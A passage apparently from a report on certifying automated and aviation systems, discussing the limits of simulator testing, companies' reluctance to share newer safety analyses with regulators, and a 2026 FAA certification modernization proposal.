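Simulator tests can rule out designs that often confuse people, but they can't show that dangerous confusion is as rare as regulators expect serious equipment failures to be. A direct check is enough for some requirements. For example, an inspector can send a driverless car a dangerous command on a test track and see whether the car rejects it.

The extra work is another obstacle, since participants in Thomas and Van Houdt's project already considered the current process burdensome. They also thought companies were reluctant to show regulators the results of newer methods, because any concerns revealed could bring more scrutiny and delay certification. A company that looks harder for coordination hazards may therefore be worse off than a competitor that doesn't. Requiring every company to look for them would remove that disadvantage but add to the burden.

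US policy is moving towards lighter regulation. The FAA's *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026) extends the comment period for a June proposal to update the rules for airliners and their engines. The FAA calls the proposal "deregulatory" and expects it to cut the cost and time of certification while maintaining or increasing safety.
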